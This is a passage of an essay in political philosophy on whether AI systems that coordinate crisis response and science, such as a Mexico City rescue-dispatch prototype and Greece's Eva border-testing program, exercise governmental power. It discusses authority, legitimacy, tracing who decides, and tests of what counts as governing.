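# Do AI systems that coordinate science and crisis response exercise governmental power?

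## What power, authority, legitimacy and government mean

A coordinating system is an AI system that ranks, allocates or directs the resources or actions of several people or organisations. Some map damage after a disaster so that aid agencies know where to go first. Others dispatch repair crews, or allocate laboratory time and computing among research groups. Ministries, civil-protection offices and funding councils have long done much of this work, and courts and voters can hold them accountable for it. When software does part of it, political philosophers and lawyers ask whether somebody is exercising governmental power through the software, who that is, and what gives them the right. The answers depend on the meanings of power, authority, legitimacy and government, which people don't clearly distinguish in everyday speech.

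Take the assignment of rescue teams after an earthquake. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Disaster Emergency Response Planning* (2025), people trapped under rubble typically have about 72 hours, and rescue teams are few. So somebody has to choose which sites get a team first. Piña-García (2026), in *A Hybrid Decision Support Framework Integrating Combined Probabilistic Spatial Modeling*, describes a prototype that would help with this choice in Mexico City. It starts from incident reports, each with a location. Every report raises the priority of the ground around it, and the effect varies with distance. Piña-García computes this effect with two different curves, one that concentrates priority tightly around clusters of reports and one that spreads it more irregularly, and then blends the two resulting maps:

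$$P(x) = \alpha P_1(x) + (1-\alpha) P_2(x)$$

Here $x$ is a point in the city, $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the two maps, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the tighter map. The program keeps the highest-scoring areas, ranks them, and passes the top three to a language model, which writes a recommendation for each, including how many teams to send.

Piña-García ran this on 40 invented reports, with $\alpha$ at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Roughly the same three areas came out on top each time, in the same order. The number of teams did not hold still:

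| Teams recommended | α = 0.5 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-ranked site | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Second-ranked site | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Third-ranked site | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 10 | 9 |

If the city has nine teams free, the recommendations use all of them when $\alpha$ is 0.5. At 0.6 they require ten, so someone has to refuse one site a team. Moving from 0.5 to 0.7 takes one team from each of the two higher-ranked sites and sends both to the third, though the earthquake is the same. The cause may be $\alpha$ or the randomness with which a language model generates text, and one recommendation per site and setting is too few to tell. The equations also contain a less visible choice. As published, they count a report by its location alone, so a collapsed building with thirteen people affected adds as much to the map as a damaged office with nobody in it.

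No one has used the prototype to dispatch anyone. The study includes no formal expert assessment, and Piña-García wants professionals to keep the final decision. If a student runs the prototype on a laptop, nobody is sent anywhere. If the city's civil-protection office runs it and orders crews to follow the list, the value of $\alpha$ may determine whether people live or die. The same is true if a charity uses it to direct its own volunteers, with no official involved. The output is the same in all three cases, so whatever would make it an act of government must lie in the circumstances of its use, such as who has to follow the list and who backs it.

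### Power over and authority

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) defines power as one-way control, the ability to shape other people's prospects, options or attitudes without their being able to do the same to you. Philosophers call this *power over*, to distinguish it from *power to*, the ability to get things done. A drone that lets a crew search a block in an hour gives the crew more *power to*. Whoever chooses $\alpha$ has *power over* the people at the third-ranked site, who can adjust nothing in return. This does not necessarily wrong them. Lazar grants that power can protect the weak from the strong, but he claims that it always needs a justification.

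Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, measures power by degree (how much A can do to B), scope (how much of B's life A can affect) and concentration (how many people A has power over). Power over rescue dispatch is extreme in degree but narrow in scope. Its concentration depends on how many cities use the same software. If twenty cities install the same program with the same preset $\alpha$, one engineer who edits that preset changes where teams go in all twenty.

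Authority is the *right* to exercise power over others. De facto authority requires only that people generally obey a body because they, or enough of the officials among them, believe it has that right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) treats this distinction as common ground among political philosophers. If a crew drives wherever its tablet directs it because it assumes headquarters backs those directions, headquarters has de facto authority over the crew. The crew's obedience doesn't establish that headquarters has the right to send it.

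The same entry separates theoretical from practical authority. A doctor has theoretical authority because her diagnosis is a reason to believe something. A dispatcher has practical authority when her orders give crews a reason to act that does not depend on what the orders say. Even a crew leader who would have picked another street has a reason to go where she is sent, because the dispatcher ordered it. On the philosopher Joseph Raz's account, the order gives the crew leader a pre-emptive reason, one that replaces part of her own weighing of the case. A damage map can have theoretical authority at most. Issuing a list that tells crews where to drive is a claim to practical authority, which knowing a great deal about collapsed buildings does not obviously provide.

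### Legitimacy as a belief and as a standard

Legitimacy is the moral acceptability of holding and using power, though writers use the word differently. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) apply it to holding power, which raises the question of why particular people may decide at all. Lazar applies it to using power within proper limits, and calls the right to use power authority. Someone judging a dispatch system needs to ask about both the holding and the use of power, because an office could save as many lives as possible and still keep its rules secret, or have taken over the job without permission.

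Social scientists often use "legitimacy" in a descriptive sense, to mean that people believe in a regime's right to rule. The sociologist Max Weber held that this belief can come from tradition, from faith in a leader or from trust in legality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains. Normative legitimacy is a moral standard, which a regime can fail to meet even if everyone believes in its right to rule. The essay *Critical Responsiveness* (2025) opens with both the descriptive question of why people put up with others' power over them and the normative question of whether they should.

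Suppose a survey finds that 85 per cent of residents trust the rescue software. That number is useful to an emergency office, because people who trust a system tend to cooperate with it. But it doesn't show that residents know how the software's equations count trapped people, or that they would accept the method if they did. Stone and Mittelstadt think public belief is an especially poor guide to automated decisions, because people stop questioning what they deal with every day, computation looks objective, and companies keep the workings secret. Their examples of misplaced trust are Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which all had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Those cases show that public belief can be badly wrong. The claim that it is even less reliable for automated systems is plausible but unproven, since it is based largely on research about institutions and digital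 platforms in general.

The political theorist David Beetham has a different objection to Weber. He holds that a power relationship is legitimate when it can be justified by people's beliefs about what would justify power. By his standard, the survey should instead have asked whether thirteen trapped people ought to count for more than an empty office, and somebody should then have compared the answers with the equations.

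### Government and governing

Government, as an institution, is the network of legislatures, courts and executive bodies that make law, settle disputes and enforce the results on virtually any subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Authority* describes the contemporary state in roughly these terms. Lazar defines the activity of governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms that determine how an institution functions, without mentioning the state. The Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy's *Legitimacy* similarly applies the standard of legitimacy to all forms of governance, including international agencies and municipalities.

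So a private body can govern, as a social media company does when it writes rules for its users' speech, applies them with software and suspends accounts. The COVID-19 pandemic provides a harder case. Contact-tracing apps could work properly on most phones only through a Bluetooth protocol built by Google and Apple. The companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not feed into health authorities' manual tracing. Lazar leaves open whether they struck the right balance. He objects that they made a decision for everybody that belonged to public health authorities.

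Conversely, a government body can act without governing, as when a state seismological service measures a tremor or a municipal fire crew lifts a slab off someone.

Anyone may dig in a rescue. Passers-by start before any official arrives, and non-governmental teams join later. But INSARAG (2021), a UN-backed network that issues guidelines for urban search and rescue, gives each state the first responsibility for organising and coordinating aid on its own territory, and foreign teams come after the affected government officially requests them. A charity that takes over dispatching rescue crews therefore does something quite different from one that sends a crew, because it takes on a job that INSARAG assigns first to the state.

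"Act of government" can therefore mean two things. On the institutional reading, the list of sites in Mexico City becomes an act of government when a public office adopts it. On the other reading, it becomes one when it sets or applies a norm that others have to follow, no matter who runs the computer. Philosophers and courts have proposed more exact tests of when a task is a governmental function.

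### Five degrees of involvement

How much the software decides also matters. A system can forecast, recommend, set a default that stands unless someone overrules it, decide, or decide and carry out the decision.

The damage maps that aid workers used after Venezuela's earthquakes of June 2026 are forecasts. They show probabilities of damage and do not confirm it, as the Croatian news report *Analiza razmjera katastrofe* (tportal) points out. Catholic Relief Services and its partner Caritas Venezuela used Microsoft's HASTE, which analyses satellite images, to find badly hit areas and prioritise assistance, according to Ya Libnan's *When disaster strikes, AI helps rescuers find where help is needed most* (2026). A human operator labels some of the images, trains a model for that event and reviews its estimates.

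Piña-García's prototype goes further and makes recommendations. In *Learning Optimal Crew Dispatch for Grid Restoration Following an Earthquake*, Amani, Ardali and Kargarian (2025) train a model that also does this, by assigning crews to a damaged power network. Conventional optimisation can take minutes to several hours to produce a plan, whereas their model is meant to support decision-makers in near real time. Apart from these two crisis tools, the entries below are illustrations, not reports of real deployments.

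| The system | In research | In crisis response |
|---|---|---|
| forecasts | A model predicts how much computing each laboratory will need next quarter | HASTE estimates which buildings an earthquake has damaged |
| recommends | A model ranks grant proposals, and a panel votes on them | The model of Amani and colleagues proposes which repair crew goes where |
| sets a default | A telescope schedule takes effect on Monday unless a committee changes it | A dispatch plan goes out after ten minutes unless the duty officer changes it |
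| decides | Software settles which samples a shared laboratory tests, and technicians work through the list | Software settles which districts get water today, and drivers deliver it |
| decides and executes | Software allots computing time and starts or stops the jobs itself | Software picks households for emergency cash and transfers the money itself |

A human can overrule either a recommendation or a default, but only a default takes effect when nobody acts. Suppose the software assigns crews to 40 sites and the duty officer has time to check 10. If the assignments are recommendations, the other 30 sites get no crew until a person acts, whereas if they are defaults, 30 crews leave for sites that no person chose.

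A higher degree does not always mean more power. Software that restarts failed computing jobs decides and executes, but hardly anyone's life depends on it. Even a forecast shapes beliefs, which Lazar counts as a way of having power over people. For example, when one damage map is the only overview anyone has, the neighbourhoods it misses may wait a long time for help.

### Who might hold the power

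The power could belong to the system, the organisation that uses it, or the developer. Under Lazar's rough test, A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, has the ability to do otherwise, and is not under the effective control of some other agent. Software that applies preset rules fails this test, and the power belongs to the people who put it in place. But if the software has learned its own rules, and runs at a speed and scale that nobody effectively controls, Lazar thinks the system itself may hold power, even if it is not conscious or a moral agent. A sceptic can answer that "the ability to do otherwise" means little for a program, and that people who choose to run something they cannot control exercise their power by making that choice.

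The organisation is the obvious candidate for holding the power, since it can discard the list. The developer may also hold power, though this is easier to overlook. Northpointe, an American company, made COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and US courts have used the scores in deciding whom to detain before trial. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that this gave Northpointe an influence over detention that the state used to hold and also changed the judges' own power, so several parties can need legitimacy because of one system. In the Mexico City prototype, the developer's role was itself divided. Piña-García chose the curves and the weights, while OpenAI trained the language model that turned scores into numbers of teams. Finding out which of these parties holds the power in a particular case requires investigating who could have changed the outcome, because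 no definition can settle it.

It is tempting to begin by asking how accurate or how fair the list is. Stone and Mittelstadt object that this takes for granted that its makers and users may decide at all, and they are right to put entitlement first. A judge of a coordinating system would do better to ask, in this order:

1. What did the system do, and at which of the five degrees?
2. Who could have changed the result, and so holds power over the people affected?
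3. Is the task a governmental function, on a philosophical test or in law?
4. What could give the holder a right to this power: better decisions, or some form of agreement or authorisation by the people subject to it?
5. Within what limits may the holder keep it, and who can take it back?

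## Finding out who decides when an AI system coordinates

To find out who could have changed a result, take one person whom the system affected and work backwards from what happened to her. Somebody enforced the result, and somebody else may have been able to overrule it. Earlier still, people decided what the system would aim at and what it would count. A full trace answers each of these questions, preferably with a name and a document:

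1. Who chose the objective?
2. Who set the weights, meaning how much one consideration counts against another?
3. Who decided which people or places were eligible?
4. Who chose the data, and how far back they go?
5. Who may overrule the output, and do they have the time and information to do it?
6. Who enforces the result, and what happens to someone who refuses?

Some of these choices matter far more than others. An investigator can find out which by changing one choice at a time, rerunning the system on the same day's records, and counting the people whose results change. If no results change, the choice gave its maker no power over anyone that day, but if a thousand change, it gave her a good deal of power, even if she thought of it as a technical detail.

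Greece's 2020 border testing is a good case to practise on because the people who built the system have described many of their choices in detail.

### How Eva chose whom to test

Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020 with far fewer COVID-19 tests than travellers. *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* describes Eva, the program that Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues built with the Greek government to ration the tests. Eva used reinforcement learning, in which the results of earlier choices guide later ones. It ran from 6 August to 30 October at 40 points of entry. In August and September it processed forms from about 41,830 households a day and allocated about 5,400 tests. After allowing for people who never turned up, roughly one arrival in six got a test.

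Each household filled in a form at least a day before arrival, giving its country and region of origin, its members' age groups and genders, and its destination. Eva sorted travellers into types, mostly by country, and estimated how common infection was in each type.

The obvious estimate is the share of recent tests that came back positive. For countries that send few travellers, this share is mostly noise. Typical prevalence was about 2 in 1,000, whereas the typical error of the raw share was at least 18 in 1,000, so it did worse than assuming that nobody was infected. Eva therefore pulled each country's figure towards the average:

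$$\hat r_k = \frac{S_0}{S_0+n_k}\,r_0 + \frac{n_k}{S_0+n_k}\cdot\frac{x_k}{n_k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of travellers of type $k$ tested in the past two weeks, $x_k$ is how many were positive, $r_0$ is the average rate across all types, and $S_0$ sets how strongly the formula pulls each estimate toward that average. Eva calculated $r_0$ and $S_0$ from the data. For illustration, suppose $r_0$ is 2 in 1,000 and $S_0$ is 300. A country with 1 positive in 50 tests and a country with 60 positives in 3,000 have the same raw share, 20 in 1,000, but the formula gives about 4.6 in 1,000 for the first and 18.4 in 1,000 for the second.

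Eva then checked whether a region, age group or gender predicted results better than the country alone. If Madrid stood out, Eva split Spain into "Madrid" and "not Madrid". Over the whole summer, this check singled out only a handful of regions and no age group or gender. A traveller's chance of being tested therefore depended mainly on where she came from and how recent arrivals from there had tested.

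Eva scored each type using an optimistic Gittins index, which adds the type's estimated prevalence to the value of the information from one more test, looking one day ahead. Always testing the types with the highest estimated prevalence would soon have left Eva without recent data on the others, and it could have missed a sudden outbreak. Eva gave a test to the highest-scoring type that still had untested passengers, recalculated the scores, and repeated this until the tests or the passengers ran out. It also tried to hold back tests at ports that had few of them, so that some remained for rarer types. Eva completed each day's allocation by the morning because remote ports lacked reliable internet.

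Laboratories took 24 to 48 hours to return results, so without a correction Eva would have kept allocating tests to a country it had little data on until the first results arrived. The designers therefore had Eva record an expected result for each test as soon as it was allocated. This left the country's estimate unchanged but reduced its uncertainty, so the next test could go elsewhere.

Bastani and colleagues computed the allocation for 1 September with and without this technical correction for slow laboratories, changing only one thing, as a trace requires. They compared two countries with estimated prevalences of 2.89 and 0.54 in 1,000. Without the correction, Eva would have tested more than half the travellers from the safer country and only about 30 per cent of those from the riskier one. With it, Eva tested nearly everyone from the riskier country and very few from the safer one.

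### How much better it did than chance

Greece had originally planned to test travellers at random. The designers estimate that over the whole peak season, August and September, Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have found with the same number of tests. In the quieter weeks that followed, the ratio was 1.36. At 5,400 tests a day and a prevalence of 2 in 1,000, random testing would find about 11 infected people a day, and Eva would find about 20 at the peak-season ratio. Penn LDI, a health-economics institute where Bastani is a senior fellow, reports a ratio of up to 4 at peak travel times.

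Random testing is a weak baseline, so the designers also compared Eva with policies that test travellers in proportion to the published cases, deaths or positive tests in their home countries. These policies followed proposals then under discussion in the European Union. Eva found about 1.3 to 1.5 times as many infections as these policies did in the peak season, but only 9 to 14 per cent more afterwards. This comparison is more informative because the policies need much the same forms and databases as Eva, so the difference comes from learning from Greece's own test results.

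All these ratios rest on the designers' estimates of what another policy would have found, as no group of ports tested travelers at random for comparison. They also measure infections found at the border, not illness prevented. Even so, they are decent evidence that Eva used scarce tests well.

### Testing a traveller and closing a door to a country

Greek officials also used Eva's estimates when considering "grey-listing", which meant stricter entry rules for a whole country, such as requiring a negative test from everyone who arrived from it. According to Penn LDI, policymakers combined the estimates with considerations of their own. Eva's designers call these decisions diplomatically sensitive. Grey-listing affected everyone arriving from a country, whereas a traveller tested at the airport was swabbed and advised to stay in until the result came. Who decided therefore needs to be traced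 separately for each use.

| | Testing a traveller | Grey-listing a country |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The designers proposed it: find infected arrivals and keep the estimates current | Officials set it |
| Weights | The designers' index of likely infections and useful information | Officials' own judgement |
| Who was eligible | Arriving travellers whose households had filed a form | Everyone arriving from the country |
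| Data | The forms and two weeks of border tests | Eva's estimates and whatever else officials considered |
| Who could overrule | Officials, who saw the day's allocation on a dashboard | Officials, who made the decision themselves |
| Who enforced | Screening staff, following a QR code | The Greek state, at its borders |
| Eva's degree of involvement | Between a default and a decision | Forecast |

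The allocation took effect through the QR code. *Does tourism affect the long term course of COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of a Greek island in 2020, describes how border staff sent travellers to the screening area or let them in depending on the code, so the staff enforced a choice they had not made. Officials could see the allocation, and the more time they had to change it before the planes landed, the more it resembled a default.

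Eva's part in grey-listing is less harmless than the word "forecast" can make it sound, because its estimates can depend heavily on the method its designers choose. The designers tested gradient boosting, a common machine-learning method, as another way to estimate prevalence. They trained it on 67,154 records, then added one invented positive case from one country and retrained it. The estimate for a seemingly unrelated country fell by 81 per cent, and the estimate for another rose by 504 per cent. The first country's estimate had been above 3 per cent, high enough for officials to discuss new entry rules for it. If the designers had chosen this method, one positive case could have taken one country off the agenda and put another on it. They rightly rejected the method for this reason, but they made that choice before anyone else had the chance to.

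The weights in the testing supply chain show the opposite problem, a choice that officials would not make openly. To plan transport between ports and laboratories, the designers needed to know how much money finding one more infection was worth, but policymakers were reluctant or unable to say. So the designers built a tool that displayed possible networks of 31 to 43 routes and how many infections each would probably find, and officials picked one. Picking a network still puts a value on finding an infection. Suppose a denser network would find four more infections a month for an extra €20,000. Officials who choose the sparser network have decided that finding an infection is worth less than €5,000, and a trace should attribute that decision to them.

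### Who invited the designers

Ένωση Πληροφορικών Ελλάδας (2020), an association of computing professionals, put some of these questions to the Greek government in *SARS-CoV-2*, asking who had selected Eva and how it had been evaluated. The ministries had not replied when the association published its statement that November, but Kimon Drakopoulos, one of the designers, had. He explained that his team had started the project itself, volunteered it to the government's COVID-19 taskforce without a tender, and charged nothing. The team then worked with epidemiologists, the civil-protection authorities and the health ministry.

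The association objected that no technical description was publicly available when the government adopted Eva, but it went too far in concluding that nobody could have assessed how well the system would work. The designers ran a pilot before the August deployment and used its data to plan laboratory capacity, so some Greek evidence existed, although outsiders couldn't check it. Chelioudakis (2020), in *ADM Systems in the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that even the official website did not make clear how recent travel affected a traveller's risk assessment.

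The association also asked for Eva's rates of false alarms and missed infections. Drakopoulos answered that the question was badly posed because the rates depend on how many people arrive and how many tests are available. He was right that no single pair of rates describes Eva, but the designers could give rates for a stated number of tests. Their later comparison with random testing does roughly that.

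The ministries had the power to adopt Eva or drop it, but they left volunteers to explain the decision. Their silence matters more than this dispute over statistics when we are tracing who decides.

### Why a low override rate proves little

Offices that use such systems often point to the human who can overrule them. Suppose officials review 100 outputs and overrule 3. The office may say that the system is nearly always right and that its officials correct the exceptions. The same number is just as compatible with officials who barely look. If they never overrule a sound output, the number of overrides is the number of wrong outputs multiplied by the share of them that officials catch. Very different offices therefore have the same override rate:

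| Wrong outputs per 100 | Share caught | Overruled | Wrong outputs that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 50% | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 |
| 30 | 10% | 3 | 27 |

Telling these offices apart requires measuring the share of errors that officials catch. An auditor can plant errors that a competent official should notice, for example by swapping two countries' estimates on a training copy of the dashboard, where a missed error harms nobody. Suppose officials catch 6 of 20, or 30 per cent. The office is then probably in the third row, where seven wrong outputs in every hundred get through and what looked like agreement is mostly deference. Because 20 errors is a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 12 to 54 per cent. Even at the top of that range, officials miss nearly half the errors.

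It also helps to test comparable officials on the same 20 cases with no recommendation. If they get 15 right, the recommendation has reduced the number of correct decisions by nine. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking for oneself, and they have documented it in flight simulators and in the reading of medical scans. If officials working alone get only 7 right, the problem is mostly a lack of training, time or information. The remedies differ, but in both cases the office is wrong to claim that its officials control the system.

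Bastani and colleagues report no override rate for Eva and no test with planted errors, so their account doesn't establish how far Greek officials deferred to it. It does show that some of the designers' collaborators looked at the allocations, which many reviewers don't do, and questioned them. These collaborators thought it wasteful to test travellers from countries with moderate estimates. The designers showed them how wide the margins of uncertainty were and explained that a country with a moderate estimate could still be risky. On the designers' account, the program was right in this case, so the episode doesn't show whether officials would have noticed a wrong allocation.

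The designers wanted Eva's reasoning to be easy to follow, partly so that officials would trust it. Clear reasoning can help a reviewer catch mistakes. When estimates are stable, a sudden jump suggests that something has gone wrong, but such jumps would have been routine with gradient boosting. But clear reasoning can also lead a busy official to stop checking. Only a test with planted errors would show which effect was stronger.

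### Whether the tool creates new power

Greece could control its borders and test travellers before Eva existed, so Eva may not have given anyone power they did not already have.

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes calls for wider public participation in designing and deploying AI. He argues that these calls are not based on a real demand for legitimation and overlap with existing governance. Stone and Mittelstadt read him as arguing that AI creates no new need for legitimation, because organisations use it within systems that are already coercive, or because it does not make coercion more pervasive. This position is quite strong in Eva's case, because the border, the quarantine powers and the responsible ministers were already in place. Health ministries often change their statistical methods, and it would be absurd to require a new mandate whenever one hires a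 consultant or buys better equipment.

Stone and Mittelstadt reply that a change in the parties or in the kind of power creates a new power relation, which needs its own legitimation however much coercion is involved. They think automation often brings such changes, because outside experts end up making substantive policy choices and existing decision-makers start to decide differently. They don't claim that every use of software needs new approval. An employer with a legal right to hire and fire, for example, can stay within that right when it uses a screening program.

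Both changes occurred in Greece. Researchers chose the formula that determined who got a test, and no Greek voter or minister had sought them out. The procedure also changed, because a traveller's chance of a test under Eva depended on the results of other travellers from her country, whereas random testing would have given every arrival the same chance. She may not object, since Eva found more infections, but her relation to the Greek state was different from what it would have been under the original plan.

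Stone and Mittelstadt are right that Eva created new relations, but their criterion needs a limit, or the thermometer supplier will need legitimation too. A sensible limit is to require legitimation only when an outsider's choice changes who gets what and the officials in charge wouldn't notice. Supplying a thermometer that meets its specification wouldn't require it. The correction for slow laboratories would, because it changed who got a test and few officials could have spotted it without the designers' help. Himmelreich's proposal to make the administration itself more democratic, instead of inviting the public into every design decision, remains attractive as a remedy. A ministry that understood and controlled the designers' choices might need little more than the authority it already had. A ministry that merely received the allocation each morning would have a weaker case for relying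 on that authority, and the extra latitude that governments claim in emergencies would not by itself give it the understanding it lacked.

### Instrument or actor

Throughout this trace, people have held the power and Eva has been their instrument. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that this description is outdated for some advanced systems, and proposes treating them as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. It argues that whereas the printing press amplified its users' power, some AI systems have power themselves because they now screen applicants, approve loans and coordinate logistics with very little human involvement.

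Like Lazar, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues don't require software to be conscious to count as an actor. They compare it with companies, which count as actors because of their place in society and their effects on it. They want institutions in which the four actors check one another. They complain that current law borrows its categories from products, platforms and infrastructure, so regulators often step in after the important design choices have taken effect.

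Eva fits this description in one respect. Its allocations determined which test results existed the next day, and so what officials could know about infection among travellers. Nobody decided in advance that a particular country would get few tests on a given day. But Eva was still an instrument. People had set the objective, the two-week window, the estimation method and the number of tests, and the program stopped when the tourist season ended and Greece went back into lockdown.

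The comparison with companies also has a weak point, because Eva had no property or directors and no court could fine or dissolve it. If officials could call Eva the actor, a traveller would have nobody to complain to. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a paper on rule by algorithms, raises a related problem. It argues that secrecy makes human rule illegitimate because it leads rulers to breach their duties to the public, and that algorithms don't seem to have such duties in the same sense. It is more sensible to conclude that these standards apply to whoever put the algorithm in charge than that algorithms need not meet them.

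The proposal to treat linked programs as one actor would help in some cases. Suppose twenty aid agencies each use a program that sends trucks wherever the other agencies' trucks are not. The programs adjust to one another all day, and one district keeps ending up with nothing. When an investigator changes one agency's settings, the other nineteen compensate and the district still gets nothing. An investigator who checks only one change at a time would conclude that nobody had any power over the outcome, although the residents are plainly subject to some. The proposal would at least direct attention to the pattern, but it would not make the programs answerable for it. The agencies could still agree on a minimum delivery for every district, so the investigator's next task is to find out who could have convened them.

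## Which functions count as governing: the philosophical tests

Having power over people doesn't necessarily mean governing them. A landlord has power over tenants and a parent over a child, but few people would call either a government. *Political Science*, an encyclopedia article that sets out the political scientist David Easton's approach, raises this objection to defining politics as the exercise of power. Anyone who accepts that definition must still explain what separates political power from parental, economic or religious power, which means they still have to define "political". Defining politics as decision-making has the same problem, because trade unions, churches and families make decisions too.

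Philosophers and social scientists have offered narrower tests, based on force, the allocation of scarce goods, the setting of norms, people's dependence, and the standing of whoever acts. One way to compare them is to ask whether the company in this invented case governs the people waiting for rescue. A river floods a valley and strands 300 people on their roofs. A private company owns all twelve boats, and no official can reach the valley before morning. The company's software ranks the roofs, and the crews work down the list. The company charges nothing and threatens nobody, but people near the bottom of the list may drown.

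### Force

Weber (1919), in *Politics as a Vocation*, defines the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force in a territory. By "legitimate" he means that people consider it so. He chose this definition because he thought the state could not be defined by its tasks, since political associations have taken on almost every task at some time and no task has always belonged to them alone. Weber therefore has no list of governmental functions, and on his view flood rescue is not governmental by nature. His definition becomes a test of functions only if we add that a task is governmental when the state backs it with force.

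That force can stay in the background, and Weber grants that it is neither the state's normal means nor its only one. A tax clerk uses no force herself, but the state may seize the property of someone who keeps ignoring her letters. Private bodies can also use force, but only as far as the state permits. If the police turn back every truck that deviates from a charity's delivery plan, the charity is directing the state's force, so it governs by this test.

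Weber also describes how a feudal vassal paid for the administration of his district himself and brought his own equipment to war, so his lord had to rely on his loyalty. Princes gradually took over these resources, until no official owned the money he paid out or the buildings and machines he controlled. A ministry that rents its dispatch program from a company that can withdraw it depends on that company somewhat as a lord depended on his vassals. The ministry still commands the police, so it remains part of the state by Weber's definition, but it has less control over its own work.

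Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, explains how a near-monopoly of force could arise without anyone planning it. He imagines people without a state who pay private associations to protect them. When clients of two associations quarrel and the associations disagree about who is right, the associations may fight. One may keep winning and take over the loser's clients. Each may win near its own base, so that clients move closer to their association or switch to the local one. Or the two may be evenly matched and agree to let a court settle such cases. In all three outcomes, almost everyone in an area ends up under one system that judges disputes and enforces rights. Competition doesn't preserve rival suppliers as it does for ordinary goods, because the value of protection depends on how strong everyone else's protector is.

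Nozick then says this dominant protective association seems not to be a state, because it lets some people enforce their own rights and protects only those who pay. He proposes a necessary condition for being a state, but no sufficient one. A state must announce that, as far as it can, it will punish everyone it finds using force without its permission. Claiming a monopoly on force doesn't make a group a state, and real states coexist with groups like the Mafia. *Minimal State*, an article on libertarianism.org, explains that the association comes close to meeting the condition because it forbids others to use risky procedures for judging its clients, and nobody is strong enough to resist. Nozick calls the result an ultraminimal state, which has the final say over force but protects only its customers, whereas a minimal state protects everyone.

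The economist Murray Rothbard thought competing protection businesses could keep order without a state. But according to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia: Individualist Anarchism vs. Minimal State*, he and Nozick agreed that no state exists until one body has the monopoly. Nozick also thinks people take disputes to state courts rather than private judges because only the state can enforce a judgment against the loser's will. By the same reasoning, a delivery plan that twenty aid agencies follow by agreement resembles private arbitration. It becomes governmental when someone can force a reluctant agency to comply.

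On this test the boat company isn't governing anyone, although it may decide who lives. A defender of the test can't avoid this verdict by replying that the company's monopoly rests on force because the police would stop neighbours from taking the boats. The police protect every shop and garden, so every owner would then be governing. A more consistent defender accepts the verdict and says that the company has a dangerous kind of power, which the law can regulate without treating the company as a government. This position is coherent, but it exempts the company from the standards for government when the people on the roofs have most reason to invoke them.

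Lazar (2024) raises a related objection in *Governing the Algorithmic City*. He imagines Pre-Emptopolis, an online world where people spend most of their time and where software has removed every option that would break the designers' rules. Nobody can hit anyone or steal anything, and forbidden messages don't go through. The designers don't need threats, and there is no law to disobey. People could still ask what gives the designers the right to choose the rules. In Horizons, Meta's virtual world, a boundary around each user's avatar already stops others from groping it.

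A follower of Weber could answer that walls are physical force too, since a locked cell confines a prisoner without any threat. Lazar himself notes that rulers have always used locks and barriers. Counting barriers as force would probably bring Pre-Emptopolis within the test, but not the boat company, which confines nobody. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson looks beyond the state, but her approach wouldn't cover the boat company either. On Lazar's account, she holds employers to the same standards as states because they too can give orders backed by threats of force. The boat company sends its boats somewhere else without giving the people on the roofs any orders.

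### Allocation

Easton's test starts from the scarcity of what people value. People settle most of the resulting conflicts among themselves, but every society has institutions or procedures that impose a settlement when they can't. Force, persuasion or improvised mediation may end a quarrel, but a stable arrangement needs regular procedures and a good chance that people will accept the results as binding. Easton therefore defines the political system as the interactions through which "authoritative allocations" are made and implemented for a society. In modern societies, specialised institutions that people call governmental make and implement these allocations. In a small tribal society, the head of a lineage may do so while also leading worship and regulating the hunt.

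Easton's definition excludes a market, where people get bread through their own bargains and no binding decision determines who should have it. It also excludes a chess club's committee, whose decisions about boards and clocks bind only the club's members. Easton does count a police officer on patrol, who changes how safety is distributed, and a government that builds a road.

The boat company certainly allocates something, but it is harder to say whether it does so authoritatively, because a woman on a roof has no order to obey, and the boats pass her by whether or not she accepts the ranking. A defender of Easton's test can look for acceptance among the crews who follow the list, the neighbours who leave the boats alone, and perhaps the mayor who tells people by radio to wait their turn. If they do so because they think they must, the company is making a binding allocation for the valley.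 The same is true of food aid, which works only while the people in the queue don't storm the truck.

The reply is reasonable, but it makes the verdict depend on how many people have to cooperate. Suppose the company replaces its crews with boats that steer themselves and that neighbours can't board without permission. Hardly anyone would then have to comply, so the allocation would be less authoritative on Easton's test, even though the company's power over the people on the roofs would be the same or greater. Automation makes this problem worse, because software that both makes and carries out decisions depends less on people's obedience than a system that sends its list to human drivers.

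### Norms

Lazar defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms of an institution, a definition that doesn't depend on obedience. He says enforcement can mean punishing people or changing the design so that the same violation can't happen again. He defines an institution as a set of roles whose content is determined by the norms, so a hospital, a football league and a network of aid agencies all qualify.

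Lazar extends the definition to what he calls algorithmic intermediaries, computer systems that carry and reshape communication or action between people. Examples include social networks, search engines, Uber and the software that monitors warehouse workers. Ordinary law penalises some of what people do but leaves them to deal with one another directly. Lazar compares ordinary law to the banks of a river and an intermediary to the bonds between the water's molecules, because the relationship runs through the intermediary. For example, a driver and a passenger who meet through Uber can do through the app only what it allows.

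Human brokers have always had some of this power, and laws and languages have had it in a looser sense. Lazar thinks intermediaries are unusual because they combine the reach of a language with the flexibility of a broker. Mark Zuckerberg could decide to alter what Facebook's users saw, whereas nobody can change a language by decree. Having such a decision-maker also makes it easier to say who is responsible. Lazar also cites Aladdin, asset-management software from the investment company BlackRock, which by his figure handles $22 trillion.

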